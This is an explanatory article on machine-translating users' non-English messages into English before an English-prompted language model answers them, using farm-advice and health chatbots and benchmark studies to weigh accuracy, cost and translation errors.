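# Translating users' messages into English before a language model answers them, and what it does to the answers

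## How a translation step works in front of an English-prompted model

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Companies, charities and public bodies build services on these models, from customer support to farm advice by telephone. The developers of a service write standing instructions for the model, often add worked examples, and attach checks that screen users' messages and the model's answers. Many developers write all of this in English, whatever language their users speak. A model set up this way is an English-prompted model.

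When a user writes in Swahili or Hindi, the service can pass the message to the model unchanged or use a translate-first pipeline. In that pipeline, the service machine-translates the message into English, the model answers in English, and the service translates the answer back into the user's language, a step called the return translation. Developers and researchers disagree about when to use this pipeline. Some translate every message, some translate none, and some translate only where they expect it to help. The choice affects whether the answer is correct, how it sounds to the user, and whether safety checks written in English still apply.

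### Why models tend to be stronger in English

A model's skill in a language depends heavily on how much text in that language it was trained on. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes training data as highly imbalanced across languages and uneven in quality. Data for less-represented languages is short at each stage of training, from the first pass over raw text to the later adjustment to human preferences, and the shortage is worse in specialised fields such as medicine and finance. Developers rarely publish exact shares. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) reports that the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, covered 119 languages, but only 7% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) came from languages other than English. Mondshine and colleagues knew of no other model with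 a public breakdown, so the figure illustrates the imbalance but does not measure it in current models.

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much text is available for training. Mondshine and colleagues classify them by their share of GPT-3's training tokens. High-resource languages have 0.1% or more, low-resource languages have under 0.01%, and medium-resource languages fall in between. Languages that do not appear at all form a separate class. In their sample, high-resource languages averaged 1,240 million tokens and low-resource languages about 5 million.

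Other researchers group languages differently. Hindi is low-resource by the GPT-3 count, but *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the high-resource group with Chinese, Spanish and German. Korean is mid-resource in that paper's grouping and high-resource in others. A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore needs to come with a list of the languages it covers.

### One question through the pipeline

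*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, most of which reason in English. In its imagined example, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rain, phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. A speech-recognition program transcribes her question in Swahili, and a translation program turns it into English. A classifying module marks the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and fetches the forecast. The language model receives the English question and the forecast, draws on planting calendars in a store of farming documents, and writes a reply in English. The translation program turns the reply into Swahili, and the farmer hears a speech synthesiser read it five to eight seconds after she asked.

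A typed message skips the two speech steps and otherwise takes the same route. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant for farmers that translates every non-English query into English and the reply back into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi or another regional language. An earlier kind of chatbot, which matched each message to a prepared topic, also used this design. Microsoft's *Make your Power Virtual Agents chatbots multi-lingual with the Translator Bot* describes software that sits between the user and the bot and translates in both directions.

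A service that accepts several languages must identify the language of a message before translating it. The farm assistant in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) uses a simple method. It compares the characters in a query with one dictionary for English and one for Hindi, and sends Hindi queries to Google's translation service. This may be enough for two languages in different scripts, though it could fail on Hindi typed in Latin letters.

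Identifying a message's language becomes hard when there are more languages to choose from. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers label web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight identification tools on it and on five other collections. No tool did well on every kind of text. The team also discarded lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying the language of such short text was not meaningful, but a chat service can't discard short messages. Web pages differ from chat messages, so the scores do not apply directly to chat. However, *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) also reports weak performance on noisy and informal writing, and *CHALIS* (2026) finds that errors are most likely in languages closely related to a bigger one and in text written in a script not usually used for its language.

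Many people also mix languages within a sentence. A tool that gives the whole message one label mislabels part of it, and the translator then processes that part as the wrong language. In an ordinary pipeline, a message wrongly labelled as English skips translation, and one wrongly labelled as a neighbouring language may come out garbled. *MixLID* (2026) proposes labelling each token separately, and its method beat the alternatives on every language pair tested.

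Translation into English can fail on a single word. Collis and colleagues report that Hindi speakers may pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*. One service transcribed this as the similar-sounding *machchharon*, which was then translated as "mosquitoes". The Hindi word for paddy, the rice crop, has two common spellings in Latin letters, *dhaan* and *dhan*, and two of the best available translation systems mistook some variants for a word for money. Translation software covers Hindi well, but these errors arose from farm vocabulary that is rare in general text and common in these services. For Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, the combined speech and translation software was often too weak to support a service.

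Mistranslated names cause similar damage. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) describe a Hindi chatbot they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who are volunteer health workers. *Asha* is also the Hindi word for hope, and the translator rendered it as "hope". The model therefore received a question about hope, found nothing on it in its health manuals, and replied that it did not know.

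A language model used as the translator may also reply to the message instead of translating it. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) uses a prompt for translating training material in bulk that tells the model to output only the translation and not to answer or continue the conversation. The prompt's developers had presumably seen this problem or expected it. If it happened in a pipeline, the answering model would receive an answer instead of the user's question.

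The English text now goes into a prompt. Mondshine and colleagues divide a prompt into the instruction (what to do), the context (the material to work on), optional examples, and the requested output. A user's message is usually part of the context, and everything around it is already in English. Any earlier translation error now spreads, because other components act on the English words. The mosquito error triggered a search on the wrong subject, so the model received irrelevant documents as well as a wrong question. Some requests also lose their purpose in English, such as a request for help with the grammar of a Hindi sentence. Unless the service adds a note, nothing in the prompt shows what language the person used.

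The model then answers the translated question. It can make its ordinary mistakes, such as inventing a fact or drawing on the wrong document. It can also give a good answer to a mistranslated question, and this looks like success within the pipeline because the answer fits the English text.

The return translation can introduce new errors or produce text that is accurate but hard to read. Test users of ASHABot found its Hindi "too pure". The team asked Khushi Baby, the Indian charity that ran the service with them, to rate the difficulty of 26 replies from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Replies translated by Microsoft's Azure translator averaged 1.92 and those translated by GPT-4 averaged 1.58, so the team switched to GPT-4. The difference is only suggestive, because there were few replies and the ratings varied widely. The return translation also has to make some choices that English leaves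 open, such as whether to use a formal or informal "you". The Layer Swap prompt makes informal address the default.

The user sees only the final translated answer. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that lay users of machine translation often know too little of one of the two languages to catch an error, and that fluent wording makes a bad translation look reliable. A farmer who receives fluent Swahili about mosquito control can tell that something went wrong, but has no such clue when a number is wrong or a "not" has been dropped.

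### The alternatives side by side

The translate-first pipeline uses an external translator, a program separate from the model that answers. In direct inference, the service gives the model the user's message in its original language. Mondshine and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for prompts written entirely in the user's language, including the instructions. They count a Swahili message under English instructions as a partly translated prompt, although a service operator would say that nothing had been translated.

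Self-translation has the same model translate the message and then answer its own translation. Wu and colleagues test a version that does both in one prompt. Self-translation needs no separate translation software, but a model that is weak in Yoruba must then translate from Yoruba, and its translation errors can still affect the answer.

One form of selective translation translates some messages and leaves others alone. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, add a detector for signs of misunderstanding and translate only when it finds them. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained to call an external translator itself. Wu and colleagues train a small classifier to choose between the original and translated routes, but it compares the answers from both, so the service must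 generate two answers to each message.

The other practice translates some parts of a prompt. In Mondshine and colleagues' notation, a configuration is

⟨I, X, E, O⟩

for instruction, context, examples and output, and each part takes the value *e* (English) or *s* (the source language, which the user speaks). A prompt without examples has three parts and so 2³ = 8 configurations. With examples it has 2⁴ = 16. The full set of 24 includes all-English and all-source prompts at the extremes.

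A service can also give the model both the original message and its English translation. After having trouble with translation, the ASHABot team tried three inputs and counted how often the model said it did not know: 32 times with the Hindi question, 35 with the English translation, and 32 with both. They chose both, although a difference of three replies is little reason to prefer any of them. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024), which describes a related hospital deployment, also recommends supplying both versions to guard against translation errors.

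| Arrangement | What the answering model receives | What does the translating | Where it is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference under English instructions | The original message | No separate step | The model's grasp of the user's language |
| Translate-first pipeline | An English version only | An external translator | Errors that the model cannot check against the original |
| Self-translation | The original, then its own English version | The answering model | Weak command of the language, at the translation step |
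| Selective translation | Original or English, by message or by part | Either | A wrong decision about what to translate |
| Both versions | The original and an English version | Usually an external translator | Longer prompts, and versions that conflict |

### Translation inside a reasoning model

The line between translating and not translating is less clear with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Kang and colleagues examined traces from five open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and found that English dominated throughout, even when the final answer was in the user's language. A reasoning model often begins by restating a non-English question in English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, likewise found that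 the models they tested almost always reasoned in English.

This inner translation can go wrong in the same way as an external one. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hindi arithmetic problem about a man who writes two five-page letters a week to each of his three remaining pen pals, at six minutes a page. That makes six letters, 30 pages and 180 minutes, or three hours. When Qwen's QwQ-32B model reasoned in English, it translated the phrase as two letters a week, left out "to each of them", and answered two hours. When the researchers made it reason in Hindi, it correctly answered three.

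Unlike a model in a translate-first pipeline that passes on only the English, a reasoning model still has the original message and can reread it to correct a bad first reading. Separate experiments examine how much of the shortfall in other languages comes from misreading the question and how much from poor reasoning afterwards.

Models also reason in English because of how they are trained, which developers can change. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites work that got a model to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little reported loss, but notes that reasoning models tend to slip back into English or Chinese.

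### How researchers score a translation

Most automatic scores compare a machine's output with a reference translation, the correct English version that comes with a test. This reference is usually the original English text.

- **chrF** measures how many short runs of characters the output shares with the reference.
- **BLEURT** is a trained model that compares the two texts and predicts how a human judge would rate the output.
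- **MQM**, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, has a judge mark each error by type and severity and deducts points accordingly. Skorobogat and colleagues treat a score above 80 as fit for use and one below 80 as a reason for human review.

When there is no reference translation, researchers can use round-trip translation, which means translating a text into another language and back, then checking what changed. Skorobogat and colleagues start with English text, so the judge only has to compare two English passages. If meaning is lost, at least one of the two translations failed, but the comparison doesn't show which.

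None of these scores directly measures whether the model will still answer the user's question correctly. Suppose a farmer asks, "How long can I store my paddy?", and the translation has "money" in place of "paddy". Most of the characters match, so chrF stays fairly high, even though the question is now about something else. A clumsy translation that kept "paddy" would be more useful to the farmer. Savoldi and colleagues make the general point that standard scores rank translation systems, but the link between those scores and a system's usefulness inside a larger service is only assumed.

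### When translating pays

A simple formula captures the trade-off in accuracy. Let

- aE be the model's accuracy on clean English questions,
- aN its accuracy on the same questions in the user's language,
- m the chance that translation keeps what the answer depends on, and
- g the model's accuracy when translation loses it.

The last of these is seldom zero, since a model can guess among listed options or recover the sense from the rest of the message. Translating pays when

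m·aE + (1 − m)·g > aN,

which, as long as aE is greater than g, is the same as

m > (aN − g) / (aE − g).

Suppose, for illustration, that aE = 0.90 and g = 0.30. If the model already scores 0.80 in a language, m must exceed 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. If it scores 0.50, m need only exceed 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. A mediocre translator can therefore improve answers for speakers of the second language and worsen them for speakers of the first.

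Kang and colleagues tested the small Qwen3-4B model on school-level mathematics, where it scored 96.5% in English, 88.0% in German and 29.3% in Swahili. When they supplied an English translation of every question, the Swahili score rose to 85.3%, while the German score rose only to 88.3%. The prompt still included the original question, so a pipeline that discards it could do worse.

The threshold also rises as models improve. On the same questions, Swahili accuracy without translation was 61.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 73.3% for the 14-billion one, while English stayed near 96%. If g is again assumed to be 0.30, translation into English would improve accuracy for the 4-billion model at any value of m. For the 8-billion model, m would have to exceed 0.47, and for the 14-billion model, 0.66. A developer who chose translation for an older model therefore has reason to repeat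 the comparison with a newer one.

The formula does not account for translating the English answer back into the user's language. If that translation preserves the answer with probability r, and a spoiled answer counts as wrong, the left-hand side is multiplied by r. With r = 0.95, m must be above 0.90 instead of 0.83 for the first invented language, and above 0.38 instead of 0.33 for the second. The formula also treats all failures alike. ASHABot forwards questions it cannot answer to senior health workers, whereas a confident wrong dose would go straight to the person who asked.

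It includes neither tone nor persona cues. Persona cues are features of wording that suggest who the speaker is or how they relate to the listener, and translation can remove or invent them even when it preserves every fact.

Translation adds cost and delay, since each exchange needs one translation on the way in and another on the way out. Collis and colleagues count at least four kinds of model call in a voice service (speech recognition, translation, the language model and speech synthesis), and all five of their services struggled to answer consistently within five seconds. They could not say which component caused most of the delay. One team cut its average wait by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, by moving the models to servers inside the country and shrinking the audio files. For that service, at least, distance and file size had added far more delay than a translation step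 could have.

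## The case for translating every message into English

Developers who translate every message point out that training data contains more English than any other language. They argue that if a model answers best in English, a service should put every question to it in English and leave other languages to translation software. They add that a team can write, test and inspect one English system more easily than a dozen systems in different languages.

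### One system to write, test and inspect

The practical argument is strongest for services with many parts. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes a farm-advice chatbot from Digital Green, a non-profit that works with smallholder farmers. For each question, the system identifies what the user wants, rephrases the question in light of the earlier conversation, ranks passages from a store of farming documents and writes an answer. The service covers seven languages, including English. Writing a separate prompt for each of the four steps in each language would make 28 prompts, and a change to one step could mean revising seven of them. If the service translates questions into English and answers back into the user's language, four English prompts are enough. The team chose translation partly because it makes adding new languages easier.

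*Kissan-Dost* also splits its work into a chain of specialised model calls. One call checks field sensor readings and writes a warning when they look abnormal for the crop, so part of the system runs without a user message.

Another reason to work in English is that most good, up-to-date farming information exists only in English, as Collis and colleagues found. These services search documents for their answers, and an English question is easier to match with an English manual, although one of the five teams built a search system that could also use Swahili material from Kenya. Translation can't supply missing local knowledge, so a farmer who asks about a crop the manuals leave out gets no useful answer in any language.

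Test questions are easier to produce in English too. Agronomists working with Collis and colleagues wrote and checked 114 questions and answers, all in English, and the team could not extend the analysis to other languages within the project. Existing test sets for low-resource languages often contain errors. Some of these languages also have no standard spelling, so a marking program that accepts only one spelling of a word may reject a correct answer.

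English records help the people who inspect a service. *Generative AI for Farming* (Loukides, 2024) reports that Digital Green's staff read 15% of the chatbot's usage logs by hand. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It accepts questions in five languages, and doctors or patient coordinators verify the answers. Doctors at the hospital often see about 50 patients a day, so they need to check answers quickly. In a service like this, an English version of each exchange would let one doctor check the answers given to speakers of all five languages.

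Developers can get some of these benefits without translating messages, because a model can follow English instructions while reading a question in Swahili. Translation adds an English search query and an English log. But a reviewer who sees only the English log would not catch an error like the one that turned mushrooms into mosquitoes. The 114 English test questions would not reveal it either, because they never pass through the translator. A proper audit requires the original message and someone who can read it.

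### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

The first influential results came from models that are now several generations old. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, paid professional translators to translate 250 English school mathematics problems into ten languages, including German, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. They kept every answer as an ordinary numeral so they could mark all the languages the same way. Then they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, giving each model a few worked examples before each problem.

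The team compared three ways for a model to solve a problem step by step. The model could read the problem in its original language and reason in that language, read the original and reason in English, or read Google Translate's English version and reason in English.

| Model | Original problem, reasoning in its language | Original problem, reasoning in English | Translated problem, reasoning in English |
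|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 26.4% | 31.6% | 45.6% |
| PaLM | 48.1% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

These averages include English, so they slightly understate the effect on the other ten languages. Translation raised GPT-3's accuracy in Telugu from 0.4% to 42.8%. PaLM gained less because it was already much better than GPT-3 in languages other than English. Its Swahili score rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, while its Thai score fell from 52.8% to 50.8%.

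Google Translate had learned from large collections of texts paired with their translations, which the language models had never seen. The improvement might therefore have come from adding a second, better-trained system rather than from working in English. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* by having each model do its own translating. They gave the model four example translations, asked it to translate the question into English, and then gave it the English version as a new question.

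On average across five kinds of task, including mathematics, common-sense reasoning and spotting paraphrases, self-translation beat direct inference in all seven models in the main experiment. The improvements were modest. The largest model, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, rose from 43.1% to 46.6%, and the smallest, with about 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 39.6% to 39.9%. Since the models did the translating themselves, they must already have had abilities that they used less well when the question was in a language other than English.

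NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, still gave better results than self-translation, though the gap narrowed as the language models grew. Among the largest models, self-translation helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones, probably because models of that period could not translate low-resource languages well enough to benefit.

Etxaniz and colleagues' set-up favours translation in one respect. Where a task had no prompts in the user's language, they made them with Google Translate, which they acknowledge generally produces worse prompts than native speakers write. Direct inference may therefore have lost some points because of poor instructions. More recent work has the same problem on a larger scale.

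### Ten languages in 2026

Wu and colleagues published a much larger comparison in April 2026. Their main test was Global-MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-choice exam-style questions per language on many academic subjects. They tested two open models, the Chinese model DeepSeek-v3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, in ten languages. They used a tenth of the questions to train a classifier that chooses between prompts, and reported scores on the rest.

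In the "native prompt", both the question and the instructions were in the user's language. In the translated version, the instructions, written in English, were to translate the question, reason in English and then choose an answer. The model therefore did its own translation and could still see the original question. A pipeline that translates the question first and discards the original could score lower, or higher if its translator were better at translating than the model.

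| Language | DeepSeek, native | DeepSeek, translated | Llama, native | Llama, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Indonesian | 85.3% | 86.0% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% | 60.5% | 76.5% |
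| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% | 54.4% | 67.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 67.1% | 69.8% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Average | 72.5% | 81.7% | 67.2% | 72.0% |

Translation raised both models' average scores, but the effect varied widely by language. DeepSeek gained 22.6 points in Yoruba and 8.0 in Sinhala, while its Chinese and Spanish scores changed by less than half a point. Llama lost accuracy in Chinese, Spanish, German and Indonesian. Llama's Yoruba score with the native prompt was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so almost any other approach would have improved it.

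Results on other tests were less favourable. Wu and colleagues ran MMLU-ProX, a harder set of questions with more than four options each, in nine of the ten languages. Translation again raised DeepSeek's average score, from 69.2% to 77.7%. Llama's average barely changed, from 53.6% to 53.9%, and its scores fell by about six points each in Chinese, Spanish, German and Indonesian. On XQuAD, in which the model has to find an answer in a passage, translation raised DeepSeek's average by 0.4 points and lowered Llama's by 1.9. That test covered only high-resource languages, where little improvement was likely.

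### How a poor translation can help most

Translation seemed to help most on the questions the model translated worst. Wu and colleagues also sorted the Global-MMLU questions by how closely the model's English version matched the original English text, using chrF among other measures. On the worst-translated tenth, DeepSeek scored 53.2% with the native prompt and 67.3% with translation, a gain of 14 points, compared with 9 points across all questions. Llama gained 7.3 points on the worst-translated tenth and 4.9 overall.

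The trade-off formula from the previous section explains how this can happen. The model translates low-resource languages badly, so m, the chance that translation keeps what the answer depends on, is low. But aN, the model's accuracy in the user's language, is also low, which makes it easier for translation to improve on it.

DeepSeek's scores illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that accuracy is 0.87 on clean English questions (aE), about the same as its best translated score across the ten languages, and 0.30 when translation loses something essential (g), slightly better than guessing. The formula then gives the value of m that translation needs to break even, and each translated score gives the value the model seems to have achieved.

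| Language | m needed to break even | m implied by the translated score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Swahili | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Yoruba | 0.16 | 0.55 |

On these assumptions, translating from Yoruba improves the answers by a wide margin even though it loses something essential in nearly half the questions, while translating from Chinese is almost perfect but falls just short of improving them. The exact values depend on the assumed aE and g. Because the model could still see the original question, m includes anything it recovered by rereading.

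Wu and colleagues conclude that whether translation helps depends on a language's resource level, not just on translation quality. Their scores fit that conclusion, but a better translator could still help with Yoruba. In the example above, raising m from 0.55 to 0.75 would add about 11 points to the Yoruba score. Better translation would add almost nothing to the Chinese score.

### What went wrong in Korean

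Korean alone accounts for more than half of DeepSeek's improvement on Global-MMLU. In Korean, the model scored 36.1% with the native prompt and 84.8% with translation. Wu and colleagues suggest that Korean was severely underrepresented in the training data, but several of their results make this unlikely.

The clearest evidence comes from a comparison of six prompts. When the team left the question in Korean and wrote only the instructions in English, the model scored 86.6%, the same as with translation. A model that had learned little Korean could not have answered those questions. With a different set of Korean instructions, which asked it to plan a strategy before answering, the model scored 77.6%. The paper's caption attributes this comparison to Llama, but the scores are much closer to DeepSeek's. In this comparison, the native prompt scored 36.7% in Korean, while in the main results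 it scored 36.1% with DeepSeek and 60.5% with Llama.

Scarce training data as an explanation for DeepSeek's low Korean score also doesn't fit well with its results in the other languages. With native prompts, DeepSeek did better than Llama in all nine of them but far worse in Korean. Wu and colleagues class Sinhala and Swahili as low-resource languages, yet DeepSeek scored about twice as high in each as it did in Korean. On the much harder MMLU-ProX questions, its scores in Chinese, Spanish and German fell by five or six points, while its Korean score hardly changed, at 35.7%. This suggests that something other than difficulty was holding the Korean score down.

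A misread answer format would explain these results better. The native prompt told the model to end with a line in the exact form "Answer" followed by a letter. Wu and colleagues translated that instruction into each language with Google Translate. If the Korean version led the model to write that line in a form the marking program did not recognise, the program would have counted correct answers as wrong. To turn a true score of about 85% into 36%, it would have had to miss nearly six in ten of the correct answers.

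Wu and colleagues do not report such a fault, so this is an inference from their prompts and scores. The Korean strategy prompt asked for the same kind of last line and also came from Google Translate, yet it worked much better, so the fault would have to lie in the wording of one particular translation. Anyone with the Korean outputs could settle this by reading a few dozen of the answers the program rejected.

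Leaving Korean out reduces translation's average advantage. On Global-MMLU, the advantage falls from about 9 points to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 4.9 to 3.6 for Llama. On MMLU-ProX, DeepSeek's advantage falls from 8.5 points to 4.1, and Llama goes from a small gain to a loss, scoring 53.7% with translation and 55.3% with the native prompt. The analysis of translation quality also includes the Korean scores, so the gaps there are probably too large as well. The large improvements in Yoruba and Sinhala do not depend on Korean.

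If the format explanation is right, the Korean result supports part of the practical argument for English. The team needed the same instruction in ten languages, and one version seems to have failed badly without anyone noticing. That is a reason to keep the instructions in English, but it gives little reason either way on translating the user's question.

### English instructions with the original question

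The main comparison in Wu and colleagues changes the instructions and the question together. A developer whose instructions are already in English needs to know the effect of changing only the question. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of six prompts, with English instructions throughout, the model averaged 83.7% when the question stayed in its original language and 84.0% when the model translated it first.

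| Language | Native instructions, original question | English instructions, original question | English instructions, translated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Bengali | 83.1% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Sinhala | 75.3% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Swahili | 75.5% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Yoruba | 45.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% |

English instructions account for most of the improvement, and for all of it in Yoruba. The explicit translation step adds another one or two points in Sinhala and Swahili and lowers the Chinese score by about one.

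The small difference is weaker support for translating every message than the headline averages suggest, but English may still matter. The model had English instructions to think step by step, and it may have silently translated the question as it reasoned. The result shows that asking the same model for a written translation adds little to what it already does.

An external translator could still add much more if it handles the language better than the answering model does. NLLB-200 did so in the experiments by Etxaniz and colleagues. The small Qwen3-4B model from the previous section gained 56 points in Swahili when researchers supplied an English version of each question. The case for translation is strongest when a weak or inexpensive model is paired with a strong translator, and services that need to keep costs down often use such models.

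The advantage of translating questions into English appears to be shrinking. When the model reasoned in English either way, translating the question added 14.0 points for GPT-3, 3.7 for PaLM and 0.3 for the model in the 2026 comparison. The tests and translators differed, so these figures show only a rough trend. DeepSeek-v3.1 and Llama-3.3 have since fallen well behind the best models of late 2026, so developers have another reason to test their own model before relying on the published gaps.

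None of these experiments tested the translation of answers back into the user's language. The answers were numerals or option letters, which a program can mark without translation, but a farmer writing in Swahili needs whole sentences in Swahili. Most of the test questions were also translated from English, which may make them unusually easy to translate back.

### How translation worked for Farmer.Chat

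Farmer.Chat is a public service that translates users' questions into English before answering them, then translates the answers back. It uses Google Translate for both steps. Digital Green launched it in Kenya in October 2023, and by the time of the 2024 paper, it had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 users in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Users can also speak their questions and listen to the replies.

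Translation made new languages easier to add. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues also found that answers generated in English and translated back were better than answers generated directly in the user's language. They give no scores for this comparison, but note that the finding agrees with a 2023 benchmark of several models. Their system used GPT-4 to filter and rank passages and GPT-3.5 for its other tasks. Translating was reasonable with those models, but that doesn't show whether a team should do it with a newer one.

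Users often wrote messages that would have been hard to interpret in any language. The team had GPT-4 rate more than 20,000 of them for clarity. It rated 53% of messages from the most active 5% of users as clear. For everyone else, the most common rating was "somewhat clear". One message was just "coffee spraying", which could refer to a pest, a chemical, a method or the right time of year. A message that short gives a translator little context, so the translator may choose a meaning the user did not intend.

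In February 2024 the team began offering follow-up questions that users could tap instead of typing, to help people who found it hard to phrase a question. At peak times, taps on these questions made up more than 45% of all interactions. The suggested questions may also have reduced translation errors, because a developer can check their wording in advance.

The service answered about 75% of questions. GPT-4 sorted the rest into three groups: 66% were on topics the documents did not cover well enough, 23% were unrelated to farming, and 11% were about crops the service did not support. There was no group for mistranslations. If the translator had turned "paddy" into "money", GPT-4 would probably have put the question in the group unrelated to farming, and the team would have had no sign that the translator was at fault.

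Translation seems to have caused little of the delay. An average reply took 9.05 seconds, of which ranking the passages took 3.15 and writing the answer took 2.71, leaving about 3.2 seconds for everything else, including translation. Users in the team's studies did not complain about the wait, but some complained about difficult language. One farmer asked for simpler English and less mathematics. The team measured readability with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence length and syllable counts and was designed for English, so a good score does not show that a Swahili or Hindi version is easy to read.

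Local usage caused problems that a better translator could not solve. Loukides calls translation the hardest problem for Digital Green and gives the example of farmers who measure their harvest in bags of rice. A bag may mean 10 kilograms to one farmer and 5 to another who sells to a different buyer. A correct translation would still leave the quantity unknown, and a model that read the original message would have the same difficulty. A local farm adviser would know to ask which bag the farmer meant, and a chatbot could ask too if its developers had prepared it to.

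Combining speech recognition with translation proved weak for smaller languages. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues list Bhojpuri among the dialects that Farmer.Chat supports, but Collis and colleagues later reported that the software for Bhojpuri was weak. For Gikuyu, Digital Green and two partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and used the recordings to train a speech-recognition model, which became the best available for the language at the time.

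When the partners connected the speech recognition system to translation software, much of the meaning was lost. Collis and colleagues suspect that accent marks caused the problem. Written Gikuyu uses a tilde over some letters, but some transcripts used a different mark or added extra ones. A native speaker can cope with the difference, but the translation models produced substantially different English depending on the marks. Improving speech recognition alone was not enough, because the software could not reliably translate the transcripts. A written service would have some of the same trouble, since people also vary in how they type these marks.

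Digital Green has since changed much of the service. Its chatbot, now called FarmerChat, moved from messaging apps to its own Android app, where pictures and menus reduce the need to type or speak. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports that the chatbot has reached more than 1 million users in five countries and describes a move towards smaller models with extra training, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini.

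Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, explain how that training works. Farming experts who spoke both Hindi and English corrected the model's answers to real questions from farmers in Bihar. The team broke the corrected answers into short factual statements, such as how much fertiliser to apply and when, and trained the model to produce them. A separate model then turned the statements into a friendly reply. After training on about 12,000 expert-checked answers, GPT-4o Mini supplied 50.3% of the facts the experts considered necessary, up from 26.2%.

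The training data are in English and Hindi, so the model might be able to answer Hindi questions without translation, but this does not establish that the live service works that way. A team might also keep one English system for its other languages because repeating the expert review in each one would multiply the work. Four experts with five to ten years' experience did the reviewing for Bihar, and advice on pests, chemicals and planting dates had to be checked again for each region.

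FarmerChat is one of the five mostly English-based services that Collis and colleagues described in January 2026. They report that the best language models can now translate and answer in a single call for Swahili and Hindi, and that teams are testing this to cut delays. The models still performed poorly for very low-resource languages.

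## The case for giving the model the user's own words

Other developers pass every message to the model as the user wrote it. They argue that a translator works only from the message, so it can drop part of what the user said but cannot learn anything more about what the user meant. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. Let X be the message, T its translation and A the answer the user needs. Then

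I(A; T) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The best possible translation only breaks even. Later components cannot restore what a worse one drops: a model that receives "mosquitoes" has no trace of the mushrooms.

The inequality applies to an ideal reader who uses everything in the text. A real model may read Yoruba so badly that it gets more from a flawed English version. The argument therefore also depends on models that read the user's language well, which its supporters say now exist for most large languages. By the trade-off formula, even a perfect translator leaves accuracy unchanged if a model is as accurate in the user's language (aN) as in English (aE), and no translator can help if the model is more accurate in the user's language.

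Direct inference is also simpler to run. As Huang and colleagues note, skipping translation saves computation and removes a part that can fail.

### PaLM 2 and 108 languages

Most early comparisons favoured translation. The result that did most to change opinion came from *Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google and Verily, a health-technology company. They tested a small and a large version of PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, on six test sets covering 108 languages. Google Translate put the text into English and, where the task called for written output, translated the output back, a step the earlier comparisons had left out. The prompt templates were in English.

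| Test | Task | Large model, translated text | Large model, original text | Share of languages where the original did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeleBele | Multiple-choice questions on a passage | 84.3 | 88.4 | 95.2% |
| XCOPA | Choosing a cause or effect | 89.6 | 93.4 | 90.9% |
| XStoryCloze | Choosing a story's ending | 97.8 | 99.1 | 100% |
| XLSum | Summarising news | 25.4 | 28.0 | 80.5% |
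| XQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 78.7 | 85.9 | 100% |
| TyDiQA-GP | Finding an answer in a passage | 81.0 | 83.0 | 75.0% |

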